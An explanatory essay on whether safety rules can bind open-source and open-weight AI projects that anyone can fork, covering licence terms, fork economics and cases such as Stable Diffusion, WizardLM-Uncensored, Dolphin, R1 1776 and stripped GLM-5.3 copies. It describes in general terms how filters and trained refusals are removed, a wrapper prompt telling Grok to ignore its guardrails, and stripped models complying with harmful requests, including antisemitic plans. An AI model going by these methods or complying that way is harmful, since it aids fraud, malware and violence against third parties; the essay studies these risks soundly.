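# Can safety governance bind an open-source AI project that anyone can fork?

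## What it means to bind a project that can be copied

Open-source software is published with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Linux and WordPress are familiar examples, and many developers of artificial intelligence release their work in a similar way. Some of their projects also adopt safety rules, such as community votes on risky features, shutdown procedures or ethics review boards. But the licence also lets anyone make a fork, a copy of the project that they develop separately under their own rules and leaders. A safety rule may therefore apply in one version of a project but not in another, and working out where it applies starts with what the licence permits.

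### What an open-source licence permits

Two organisations maintain the definitions that most such licences follow. One is the Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out its four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. These freedoms must be permanent, so software is not free if its developer can later revoke the licence or tighten its terms. The other is the Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, which judges licences by ten criteria, though its staff regard the two definitions as leading to the same result in practice.

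Two of the ten criteria in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) determine which safety conditions an open-source licence can include. Clause 5 forbids a licence to discriminate against any person or group, and clause 6 forbids it to exclude any field of endeavour. The stated aim of clause 6 was to let businesses take part. It gives business and genetic research as examples of fields that a licence may not exclude, but developers worried about biological weapons might now want to restrict genetic research.

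Three conditions that a cautious AI project might want in its licence conflict with the Open Source Definition. "Nobody may use this system to develop weapons" excludes a field of use, which clause 6 forbids. "Only vetted researchers may use it" excludes people, which clause 5 forbids. "Anyone may use it, provided the safety filter stays on" conflicts with clause 3, which requires a licence to allow modified versions. Clause 7 gives every later recipient the same rights, with no further agreement to sign. In Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017), a correspondent asked whether a new licence could prohibit hacking, and the answer was no, because the clause would restrict a field of use.

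The Open Source Initiative accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Its Open Source AI Definition applies this principle to AI systems, which people must be free to use and modify "for any purpose". The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the definition has no safety limits because it does not enforce responsible practice, though developers remain free to follow such practice, and because regulation is a separate conversation.

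Stallman also gives a non-commercial argument for this in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He points out that people disagree about which activities are wrong, and that an operating system combines hundreds of components. If each author banned the uses he or she disliked, nobody could rely on the whole system for anything. The law against fraud still applies to someone who commits fraud with free software, and authors still decide which functions to build.

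A safety filter is a function in just this sense. Under the GNU Project's definition, a program that rejects certain inputs is still free, because its users may strip out the code that does the rejecting. So an open-source project can ship a filter, but it cannot oblige anyone to keep it. (Licences that do forbid harmful uses exist, at the price of the open-source label.)

### Running, altering and forking

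The simplest way to use a copy is to run it unchanged. People who self-host, meaning they run the software on machines they control, get whatever safeguards the release contained and keep them until they change something.

Anyone who copies a project may also alter the copy and tell nobody. The GNU Project says users can make private changes "without even mentioning that they exist", so a project has no way to count or review them. Changes can stay private even when the public uses the altered program. The Open Source Initiative does not count letting people use a program on one's server as distributing it, so under most licences a firm could run an altered copy as a website for thousands of customers without publishing its code. A few licences, including the Affero GPL, close this gap by requiring the operator to offer users the source.

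A published fork has its own users, who depend on its maintainers (the people who review and accept changes) for fixes and updates. The original project becomes the fork's upstream, and the fork may keep taking code from it. Maintaining a published fork takes much more work than making a private edit, and the licence may require the fork to have a different name.

The right to distribute a changed version of a project does not include a right to take part in the original project's development, as the GNU Project clarifies. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which the licensing lawyer Richard Fontana called modification a local freedom and participation a collective one. Open-source licences grant the freedom to modify, while votes and boards regulate participation. A project can therefore have elaborate rules about who decides and still have no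 control over what a stranger does with their own copy.

### Code, weights, data and service

Besides program code, which handles requests, loads the model and connects it to other tools, an AI project has weights and training data, which ordinary software lacks. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learns from the training data and that determine its output. Many projects also run a hosted service, a copy of the system on their own computers that people reach through a website or a programming interface.

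Once a project has published its code and weights, anyone can copy both exactly. Training data is harder to share. The Open Source Initiative distinguishes data that developers can reshare, public data that others can inspect while it stays online, data that others can obtain or buy, and data that nobody may lawfully share, such as medical records. Its AI definition accepts a detailed description in place of data in the last class, a compromise that *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes as contested. Many developers publish less than the definition requires. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code come with them. The weights matter most for safety because people need them to repurpose a model, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats access to them as a more pressing concern than legal restrictions.

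Outsiders can build a rival service from the same code and weights, but they cannot copy the project's hosted service, because the project keeps its own computers, user accounts and logs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

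How people remove a safeguard depends on which of these parts contains it. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can trivially disable a filter in the program code outside it. Removing a refusal that developers have trained into the weights takes more work, typically fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

Apertus is a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, and nearly every part of it is open. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) release the weights and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, list every training dataset, and publish the charter of values that guides the models' behaviour. They acknowledge that later training can remove the models' refusals, so before release they also tested versions with the refusals stripped out. They also write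 that someone who disagrees with a principle in the charter "can see what to change, and retrain".

### The official version, the participants and the copies

A rule can bind the official version, which is the release that carries the project's name and comes through its own repository and update channel. An open licence does not give this control away, because the project keeps its trademarks and somebody has to own the update servers. WordPress.org showed how much power this gives in September 2024, when it cut off WP Engine, a large hosting company. joost.blog's *Stewarded open source is not enough* recounts that WP Engine's customers lost their plugin and theme updates overnight, with no breach of the software's licence. They still had the code but no longer received new versions.

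A rule can also bind the people who take part in a project, but its authority rests on their consent. Karl Fogel explains in Producing OSS's *Social and Political Infrastructure* that open-source licences give no party more power than any other to decide how people change or use the code. Even a project's "dictator" therefore leads only those who choose to follow. The project can, however, withdraw things that participants value. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022), David Gray Widder describes interviews with developers of a tool for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The developers refused technical help to users who made pornography of women without their consent and banned them from the project's forums and chat rooms, but acknowledged that these users could still get the software and run it.

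Safety governance is hardest to apply to copies, meaning any instances of the code or weights outside the project's control, altered or not. A project's decision affects a copy only if the copy's owner installs an update. Apertus requires people who download its models from the official page to agree to an acceptable-use policy first. But Apache 2.0 allows them to pass the weights on, and whoever receives that second copy may never see the policy. Governing that copy takes something other than the project's own procedures, such as a safeguard that survives retraining, a hosting site that takes copies down, or a court.

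### A vote to add a filter

Suppose a project called Marten publishes an AI assistant that writes and runs programs. It releases the code and weights under an open-source licence and also runs a hosted service. After a bad incident, its maintainers vote 90 to 10 to add a filter that checks the model's input and blocks requests for malicious software. The filter is a few hundred lines of code, and the weights don't change.

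On the hosted service, the change reaches everyone at once, including people who never heard of the vote. Self-hosters get the filter when they install the next release, which turns it on by default. A company that builds its own product on Marten gets it the next time it takes code from upstream, unless its engineers leave it out.

One of the ten dissenters is a maintainer with the right to accept changes into the official code. The vote binds her while she stays. If she merges a change that disables the filter, her colleagues can reverse it and take away her access. She can keep arguing and ask for a new vote. She can also leave with a complete copy of the code and weights and publish a fork without the filter, under another name if necessary. The 90 votes do not apply to that fork.

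A user who does not update keeps the old release, which has no filter, though he may have no opinion about the filter. Marten cannot recall his copy, and its licence lets him run it indefinitely. Such neglect can be very common where updating takes some effort. Bitdefender's *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* describes a survey of 3,242 broadband users in which 84% had never updated their router. Routers are a loose comparison, since much modern software updates itself. Still, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix, whereas the host of a closed model can roll one out to everybody.

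The last person installs the new release, deletes the line that calls the filter, and restarts the program. This doesn't breach the licence. If he goes on to write malicious software, he may well commit a crime, but that was already a crime before the vote. If Marten had instead trained a refusal into new weights, this person would have had to fine-tune the model to remove it, or just go back to the old weights, which plenty of people still have.

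### Two views of what the vote achieved

On one view, the vote was symbolic. The filter exists to stop people who want malicious software, but they are the ones with a reason to delete it, and everyone else loses a little convenience. Open weights make the problem worse, because one skilled person can remove a safeguard and share the result with many unskilled people. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face associated with removing safeguards. Someone can hold this view without thinking Marten's members were foolish or insincere, only that they voted on the wrong thing.

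The opposing view is that whoever governs the official version governs most of the use, because most people use what they are given. UIE's *Do users change their settings?* (2011) found in repeated trials that ordinary users rarely change a program's settings, though programmers and designers often changed more than 40% of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Guardrails can also be worth having as one layer among several, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), even though people can remove them cheaply.

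The second view relies on users of AI models staying with official releases, but how far they do so is less certain than the view requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that fine-tuned models drew 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining 16% and compressed models 4%. All of these are derivative models, made by altering the weights of a published one. But a developer's own chat model is often a fine-tuned version of its own base model, so the figures do not measure how many people have left official releases.

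The share of users who keep the filter can differ widely from the share of harm it prevents, so even a firm figure for the first would not settle the dispute. Suppose Marten has 10,000 users and 9,500 of them run the official version with the filter on. If the danger is an accident, such as an ordinary user's assistant picking up a hidden instruction from a web page and writing malicious code, then everyone is about equally exposed and the filter covers about 95% of the risk. Now suppose the danger is deliberate misuse. If 50 of the 10,000 users want malicious software, and 40 of them delete the filter or find a version without it, the filter stops 10 of the 50, or 20%, while 95% of users still run the official version. Both camps could accept this arithmetic but would disagree about which danger is the serious one and whether 40 is the right number. That number depends on how hard the filter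 is to remove and how easily people can find a copy without it.

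## What a fork costs, and why removing a safeguard is cheap

The dissenters in Marten's vote could start a rival project, and a user could delete the filter from his own copy. People loosely use "fork" for both. Starting a rival project is slow, public and expensive, so leaders take the threat of it seriously, while deleting the filter takes almost no time or money.

### How the threat of a fork restrains leaders

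Fogel argues in Producing OSS that the possibility of a fork holds a project together. A fork divides the developers and duplicates their work, so almost everyone loses by it, and people compromise more readily as the threat grows. He compares a project leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory at any time and move to the copy. Such a ruler would have to govern more carefully than one whose subjects could not leave. Forks are rare, he says, because leaders usually give way before developers revolt.

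The threat of a fork can also replace written procedure. Peterson explains in *Governance without rules* (2019) that industry standards bodies need detailed rules to keep the process fair, because a dissatisfied member usually cannot take a half-finished standard elsewhere and still get the industry to adopt it. Open-source contributors can take the code elsewhere, so their project can begin with little more than a licence and add rules when it needs them.

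The right to fork affects the software, the community around it and the wider industry. A company cannot easily push customers onto a new version by ending support for the old one, because somebody else may keep the old one going. Michael Widenius, who wrote the original MySQL database, forked it as MariaDB because he doubted how its new corporate owners would run it. Contributors to the OpenOffice office suite left to start LibreOffice in 2010. The Finnish company Jolla built a business on MeeGo, a phone operating system that Nokia had abandoned.

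*Hackers on Forking* (Nyman, 2014) reports interviews with 11 programmers, most from Finland. Ten said that forking is always acceptable, whatever they thought of a particular fork. One said that the right to fork "reduces tyranny", because a founder can decide only so much before others leave with the code. But a programmer also described forking as a weapon, since a company that does not get its way can tell a project, "I will fork and take all my force with me." The interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, because the sample was small and Nyman found most of the programmers through referrals from one another. They do show that some programmers think the threat of forking is useful to strong parties as well as weak ones.

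The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Leaders have more reason to listen to complaints from people who could credibly leave. Yet easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to go, and those who remain complain less. Loyalty delays exit and gives complaints time to work. Someone who leaves a firm or a party normally gives up whatever it owns, whereas a programmer who forks a project leaves with all the code.

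Pressure from contributors can protect a safety rule or weaken it. If Marten's leaders switched the filter off to please a sponsor, contributors who wanted it could threaten to leave and might get it back. If a company that supplies half of Marten's code disliked the filter, it could make the same threat to get it weakened. Either way, the leaders would give in because they might lose people they need. A user who deletes the filter from his own copy takes nothing away from them, so he has no bargaining power, but he doesn't need any because he already has what he wanted.

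### How often forks happen and survive

*A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) identified 220 forks from about 1,500 pages of the English Wikipedia. Technical disagreement was the main reason for 27% of them. Another 20% took over a project that its developers had abandoned or seemed likely to abandon, 13% aimed to give the community more say, and 7% followed a falling-out among the developers.

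By 2011 the original and the fork were both still active in 43.6% of cases. Only the fork had survived in 29.8%, only the original in 13.8%, and neither in 8.7%. Another 3.2% had merged again. Many of the surviving forks were rescues of dying projects, which makes forking look more successful than it is. Excluding those rescues, only the original survived in 30 cases and only the fork in 21, so a rival fork still had a fair chance. The sample also favours success, because a small fork abandoned within a month would rarely appear in an encyclopaedia.

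Newer studies use GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, where "fork" is also the name of a button that copies a project into one's own account. Most people press it to prepare a change to offer to the original project. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, found 15,306 hard forks, meaning copies that develop independently. They also interviewed 18 owners of hard forks or of the projects behind them. The old stigma against forking had largely gone, and many hard forks had grown gradually out of copies first made to contribute to the original.

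*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular GitHub projects. It kept those with a new commit (a recorded change to the code) within the past year, at least ten stars from other users, and at least 100 commits of their own. Only 3,820 forks, or about one in 1,500, met all three criteria. Few of the other owners had set out to build a rival, so this is not a failure rate. Most of the discarded forks were drafts of contributions, mirrors, or lightly changed copies that kept taking updates from the original project.

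Neither of the two samples with published criteria for size or independence would include a copy of Marten without its filter. Robles and González-Barahona counted a fork only if it had a new name, its own website and other infrastructure, and a separate community of developers. Zhu and colleagues required 100 commits, but deleting a filter takes only one. The survival figures therefore describe rival projects and don't measure how many stripped copies exist or how long people use them.

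### Forks that followed a licence change

Some of the best-documented recent rival forks began when a company put its open-source project under a more restrictive licence. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counts about 18 such relicensings by vendors from 2018 onwards and finds only five lasting forks. She examines three of them in detail by identifying who employed the regular contributors.

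Elastic changed the licence of its search engine, Elasticsearch, in February 2021. Amazon, which sold Elasticsearch as a cloud service, launched a fork called OpenSearch in April. Only nine people made ten or more commits to its main repository in the first year. Seven of them worked for Amazon and wrote 80% of the new lines.

HashiCorp did the same in August 2023 with Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure. Thirty-one people from 11 organisations each made at least five commits to the fork, OpenTofu, in its first year. None of them had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn the code as they went. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the additions.

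Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, had depended much more on outsiders. In the year before its licence changed in March 2024, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits. In the six months after the change, no outsider made five or more. The fork, Valkey, started eight days after the change. Within six months it had 29 regular contributors at 10 companies, and 18 of those contributors had worked on Redis. By the end of its first year it had 52 regular contributors at 13 companies, according to Foster's *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (2026).

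Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024, and Redis did so in 2025. This resembles Fogel's picture of leaders who give way, but both companies acted only after they had been forked, and contributor counts are not enough to determine whether the fork was the reason. The cases are better evidence of what a rival fork requires, since each of these three had companies behind it that could assign paid staff to the work. Most of the 18 relicensed projects never got a lasting fork, although anyone could have started one from the last open-source version.

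### When a fork pays

A simple inequality helps to compare a rival with a stripped copy. Suppose a fork has n users, and each of them gains b a month by using it in place of the original, for T months. Starting the fork costs F, and keeping it going costs m a month. The fork is worth its cost when

nbT > F + mT.

Dividing both sides by bT gives the number of users that the fork needs:

n > m/b + F/(bT).

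The second term shrinks as the fork lasts longer, but the first does not. If the users' combined monthly gain is less than the monthly upkeep, the fork is a net loss however long it runs.

This example uses Marten and invented prices. Each user who prefers a version without the filter gains $5 a month, and the comparison runs for 24 months. A full rival costs $200,000 to set up, plus $10,000 a month for each of four maintainers. A programmer whose time is worth $50 an hour can instead spend one hour deleting the check and then leave the copy alone, or spend an hour every month deleting it from Marten's latest release.

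| | Full rival | Copy left alone | Copy that follows each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | $200,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Monthly upkeep, m | $40,000 | $0 | $50 |
| Total cost over 24 months | $1,160,000 | $50 | $1,250 |
| Users needed at $5 a month each | 9,667 | 1 | 11 |

The rival would need nearly all of Marten's 10,000 users, or 3,667 with one maintainer instead of four. An unmaintained copy needs only its owner, who breaks even after ten months, or in about two weeks if he values being rid of the filter at $100 a month. The prices are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to close the gap between the rival and the unmaintained copy.

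The two kinds of fork also differ in whether the people who benefit supply the money and work. The inequality adds up the gains of all users, but users of an open-source project seldom pay for it, so thousands of people may want a rival that nobody will fund. Amazon funded its fork because it had a cloud business to protect. Volunteers sometimes create rivals too, as they did with Devuan, a breakaway from the Linux distribution Debian. Besides money, a rival needs maintainers who can learn the code and users who will report faults, and it has to make a new name known. Someone who deletes a check for his own use does all the work himself, keeps the whole gain, and doesn't have to persuade anyone.

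If he then publishes the copy, everyone after him only has to download it. The same is true of the derivative models without safeguards that people already share, because a refusal trained into the weights raises F only for the first person to remove it.

The inequality leaves out harm to third parties. A copy without the filter may be worth $5 a month to its owner and cost someone else thousands, and the owner still comes out ahead. The usual argument for forking is about badly run projects, where the people who judge the fork will live with the result. It doesn't extend to safety, because the victims of malicious software have no say in whether someone copies Marten.

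### Do copies go stale?

A supporter of Marten's vote could object that keeping a copy takes work. Programmers regularly find security holes in old code, and a copy that nobody maintains doesn't get the fixes. Over time, its owner would have to choose between the secure official version and a copy with known security holes.

There is good evidence for this kind of ageing. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) traced known vulnerabilities through a huge public archive of code and found 1.7 million forks whose latest version seemed to lack a fix that existed elsewhere. Not all of these were vulnerable, since some had repaired the hole in another way or no longer contained the faulty code. The researchers checked 195 cases by hand, in forks with a real following, and judged 135 to be vulnerable. Maintainers replied about 13 cases and confirmed nine, and most of those who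 replied said they lacked the resources to keep up.

Active forks also lag. Zhu and colleagues measured how long 33,767 changes took to get from the developer who wrote them to the last fork that adopted them. The median was about three days, but a tenth took more than 50, and the sample left out changes that never arrived. They also describe tokio-tar, a fork of a library for unpacking archive files. Many other programs depended on it, but its maintainers had effectively abandoned it by the time a serious flaw came to light in 2025. Its users had to move to another fork to get the fix.

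How far this deters anyone depends on how fast the copy loses its value. If the monthly gain starts at b and shrinks by a fraction d each month, the gains over an unlimited time add up to b/d. The user who spent $50 and gains $5 in the first month will come out ahead if d is below 10%, so the copy would have to lose half its value in under seven months to deter him. The user who gains $100 covers his costs within the first month and can ignore the later decline. Security holes are also less of a risk to someone who runs an assistant privately than to a company that offers one to the public.

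An easier way round the problem is to start again from each new release. The copy in the last column of the table gets every upstream fix for $50 a month, because a programmer can usually reapply a one-line deletion quickly. A rival that has rewritten large parts of the code has a harder job, since each upstream fix may need adapting before it works there. Ageing is therefore a bigger problem for forks that have changed a lot of code than for a copy that has only removed a check.

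A downloaded model does not lose capabilities as it ages. The program that runs it needs security fixes, but the owner can update that program and keep the old weights.

The old model keeps its abilities but falls behind newer models. This matters where defences keep improving: for example, malicious software that got past last year's defences may fail against this year's. It matters much less for faking sexual images of a real person, because a model that could already do this well enough still can. A better official release may tempt some owners of old models back, but only those who want the new abilities more than they want to avoid the safeguard. Even they can avoid the safeguard if somebody removes it from the new release too.

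### How many people leave the default

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers a rough test of whether many people will remove a safeguard when doing so is easy. Its source code is open, but Microsoft's official build sends usage data to the company. VSCodium is a free build from the same source with that tracking turned off, and trying it takes little more than a download.

In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 75.9% of respondents used Visual Studio Code. Stack Overflow also asked which tools people wanted to use in the coming year, and 5% named VSCodium. Of those who already used VSCodium, 56.7% wanted to continue. These continuing users are part of the 5%, so all current users together can have made up at most 5% divided by 0.567, or about 9% of respondents. (The same calculation for Visual Studio Code gives a ceiling of 78%, just above its actual share.)

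So even among software developers, who change their settings far more readily than other people, fewer than one in ten used the version without tracking. The comparison is imperfect because people can also turn off much of the tracking in the official editor, and some who dislike it will have done that instead of switching. But users also seem slow to move in the Redis case, where the fork, Valkey, had strong backing and most of the outside contributors. In 2025, the year after the split, 23.5% of respondents wanted to work with Redis and 4.9% with Valkey. These figures measure what people wanted to use, so they are only a rough guide to what they ran.

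Forks that add something have done better. Cursor and Windsurf both began as forks of Visual Studio Code and build AI assistance into the editor. Visual Studio Magazine's *Stack Overflow Dev Survey* (2025) reports that 18% of developers use Cursor and 5% use Windsurf. For most of Marten's users, a copy without the filter would be like VSCodium, which removes something they seldom notice. But it would be more like Cursor for someone who wants malicious software, because it would do a job that the official version won't.

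## Copies made to remove safeguards

Since at least 2022, people have copied AI models to make them do things the official versions will not. Some switched off a filter in the program code, while others altered the model itself so that it stopped refusing requests.

### Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. Its developer, Stability AI, released it to the public on August 22, 2022. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, considered it crucial that Stability AI, unlike OpenAI with DALL-E, had released the whole thing, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

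The safeguard, a separate piece of software in the same package, tried to detect and block offensive images. Users could turn it off, as Mind Matters (2022) reported that same month. Some people got the model before its official release, through a leak on the message board 4chan. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate".

After that, the company could restrict only its later versions. It released version 2.0 in November, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, judged the pictures noticeably better. According to Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator’s Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work by Other*, the new version also limited adult images and the imitation of living artists' work, which some users called censorship. Those users could keep using an older version.

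Many people kept using version 1.5, which predates the restrictions, or went back to it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, recorded more than three million downloads of it a month. It was still one of the two most popular versions on Hugging Face more than two years after version 2.0 came out. Most of its users may have had reasons unrelated to nudity, such as the hardware they owned, but a better official release with tighter limits did not end use of the old one. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* now limits the company's commitment on safeguards to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes versions developed by others.

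### The first uncensored chat models

Chat models' refusals are usually trained into the weights. In 2023 the developer Eric Hartford published WizardLM-Uncensored, an altered version of a chat model that a group at Microsoft had built on Meta's LLaMA. In July, less than five months after LLaMA came out, Thompson's *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (2023) described a new generation of chatbots without the usual guardrails. Hartford's reason, quoted in Hot Air's *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023), was that "this is about ownership and control".

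Such models don't always comply. For 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI That Will Tell You How to Kill*, a reporter asked three models for a plan to round up all the Jews in the United States. ChatGPT declined. Dolphin, another of Hartford's models, explained why the question was bad, but offered some ideas when the reporter pressed it. WizardLM-Uncensored made suggestions.

Dolphin spread widely. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards, and 499 of them (30%) rely on the Dolphin family, mainly because a popular catalogue of models for home use conveniently offers Dolphin by default. Venice.ai later paid Hartford to make a version for its commercial service, and volunteers republished that version 73 times. Meta and the WizardLM group could train firmer refusals into their next models, but they could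 not restore refusals to Hartford's models.

### Roop and its forks

The face-swapping program roop, also from 2023, needed only one photograph to put a person's face into a video. Its code included a check that rejected nudity. The developer later stopped working on roop, and others continued it under new names, in some cases without the check.

Roop had even less influence over its forks than Stability AI had over old copies of Stable Diffusion, because Roop had no later version to offer. The deepfake developers Widder studied could refuse people technical help or ban them from their forums, but Roop could do neither once it had closed. The forks run on people's own computers, so nobody has a reliable count of their users.

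### R1 1776 and Chinese censorship

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before it answers. R1 tended to refuse or repeat the official line when asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. About four weeks later Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published a version retrained to answer such questions. It named the model R1 1776, after the year of American independence, and released the weights for anyone to use. DeepSeek had chosen the MIT licence, which permits any alteration, so it had no grounds to object.

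Whether Perplexity removed a safeguard depends on whose rules define one. Chinese regulators treat political content as a safety issue, while Perplexity treated R1's failure to discuss it as a defect. The same permission that let Perplexity retrain R1 to discuss Tiananmen would let someone else retrain it to help with fraud.

### A commercial copy of GLM-5.3

The Chinese lab Z.ai released the open-weight language model GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. Within about a month, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, was selling a version without many of the usual safeguards. The company's name is a common term for removing a model's refusals. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that Abliteration advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and offers the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents.

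An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they cannot make images or video. This safety rule has the same limitation as Z.ai's, because anyone who dislikes it can go back to the original GLM-5.3 weights and remove the safeguards without keeping either company's limits.

Other people were already publishing copies with the safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, found several on the site, including one whose makers said they had tested its ability to write ransomware. In early October, Hugging Face took down a copy whose name advertised its use for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still offered another copy of GLM-5.3 without safeguards to users who accepted certain conditions, and claimed that it refused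 only 7.5% of harmful requests.

These copies matter more than the chat models of 2023 because the underlying model can do more. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Z.ai cannot recall this release, though it can train the next one differently.

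### How many stripped models people have published

Several groups have tried to count altered models on public sites. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the most detailed academic census of altered language models. Journalists have mostly relied on uploaders' own labels, as in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Hawkins and colleagues did something similar for image models on Civitai, a site where people share them.

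| Source | What it counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Altered language models on Hugging Face, to September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608 repositories |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Stripped models and related files on Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026 | Keywords and known publishers, then sorting by an AI model | 12,360 repositories, including 3,471 original models |
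| NPR | Models on Hugging Face labelled "abliterated", May 2026 | Uploaders' labels | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models on Hugging Face with any of several such labels, July 2026 | Uploaders' labels | More than 6,500 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Image models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", to December 2024 | Uploaders' tags | 34,439 models |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The 12,360 repositories also contain far fewer different models, because two thirds of them (8,164) are compressed versions of stripped models that someone else had already published, usually made to run on an ordinary computer. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions. These copies make a model much harder to withdraw, because deleting the original leaves them in place.

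Keyword searches can include models that don't belong and miss ones that do. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* started with 17,727 candidates and discarded 30% as false matches, but an AI model did the sorting and no human checked it. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models built for storytelling rather than for evading safeguards. Searching for labels also misses models whose safeguards were removed but which have innocuous names or were never published. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to find models similar to a small set of known examples, and arrived at a total of about 11,000.

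The growth is easier to establish than the total. Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025, when software that automates the work became available, and about 338 a month afterwards. Both figures were produced by the same method, so they are better evidence of an increase than the difference between any two rows of the table. The number of producers also rose, from about 640 to more than 1,055, most of whom had published only one model.

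These copies are still a small part of what people share. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's dataset were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face when he collected the data.

### What the altered models will do

Sokhansanj also tested how well the alterations work by giving 50 unsafe requests each to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones, all small enough to run on high-end home computers. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. On requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for tricking people out of their passwords, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. The alterations worked as well on smaller models as on much larger ones.

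Individual models varied around these averages. One of the five official models, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had retrained, complied with 39% of the requests without any tampering. Some of the 50 requests tested whether models followed Chinese rules, including those on social stability, so a model could be scored "unsafe" for answers that many people outside China would want it to give. A model counted as complying if it gave at least a partial answer, even if the answer was wrong or a criminal couldn't have used it.

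*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a similar gap on requests related to terrorism. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism put such requests to 27 models, two of them stripped of safeguards, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But the safeguards on the other models were unimpressive. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a warning and then supplied the content. A stripped copy helps a criminal only to the extent that it will do more than an official model can already be talked into doing, and for some requests that difference is small.

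### From downloads to use, and from use to harm

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the models in his census. A single popular official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had nearly as many at the time, with 38.4 million. Downloads also don't show how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts, while someone who downloads it once can use it for years or pass it to friends. No figure was available for about a tenth of the repositories.

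Published applications are closer to actual use, since someone has built something with the model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* classed 411 of its 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their stated purpose was hacking, fraud, malicious software or similar. The other 75% could be used for good or bad ends. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each. Most are therefore probably small personal projects, though even a little-known application can be used for crime.

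Evidence about actual users is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a member of a crime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was referred to software that removes safeguards. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* covers two uncensored chatbots on sale to criminals. One ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The other appeared to be a layer on top of xAI's chatbot Grok that told it to ignore its guardrails, a form of misuse that doesn't require a copy of the model.

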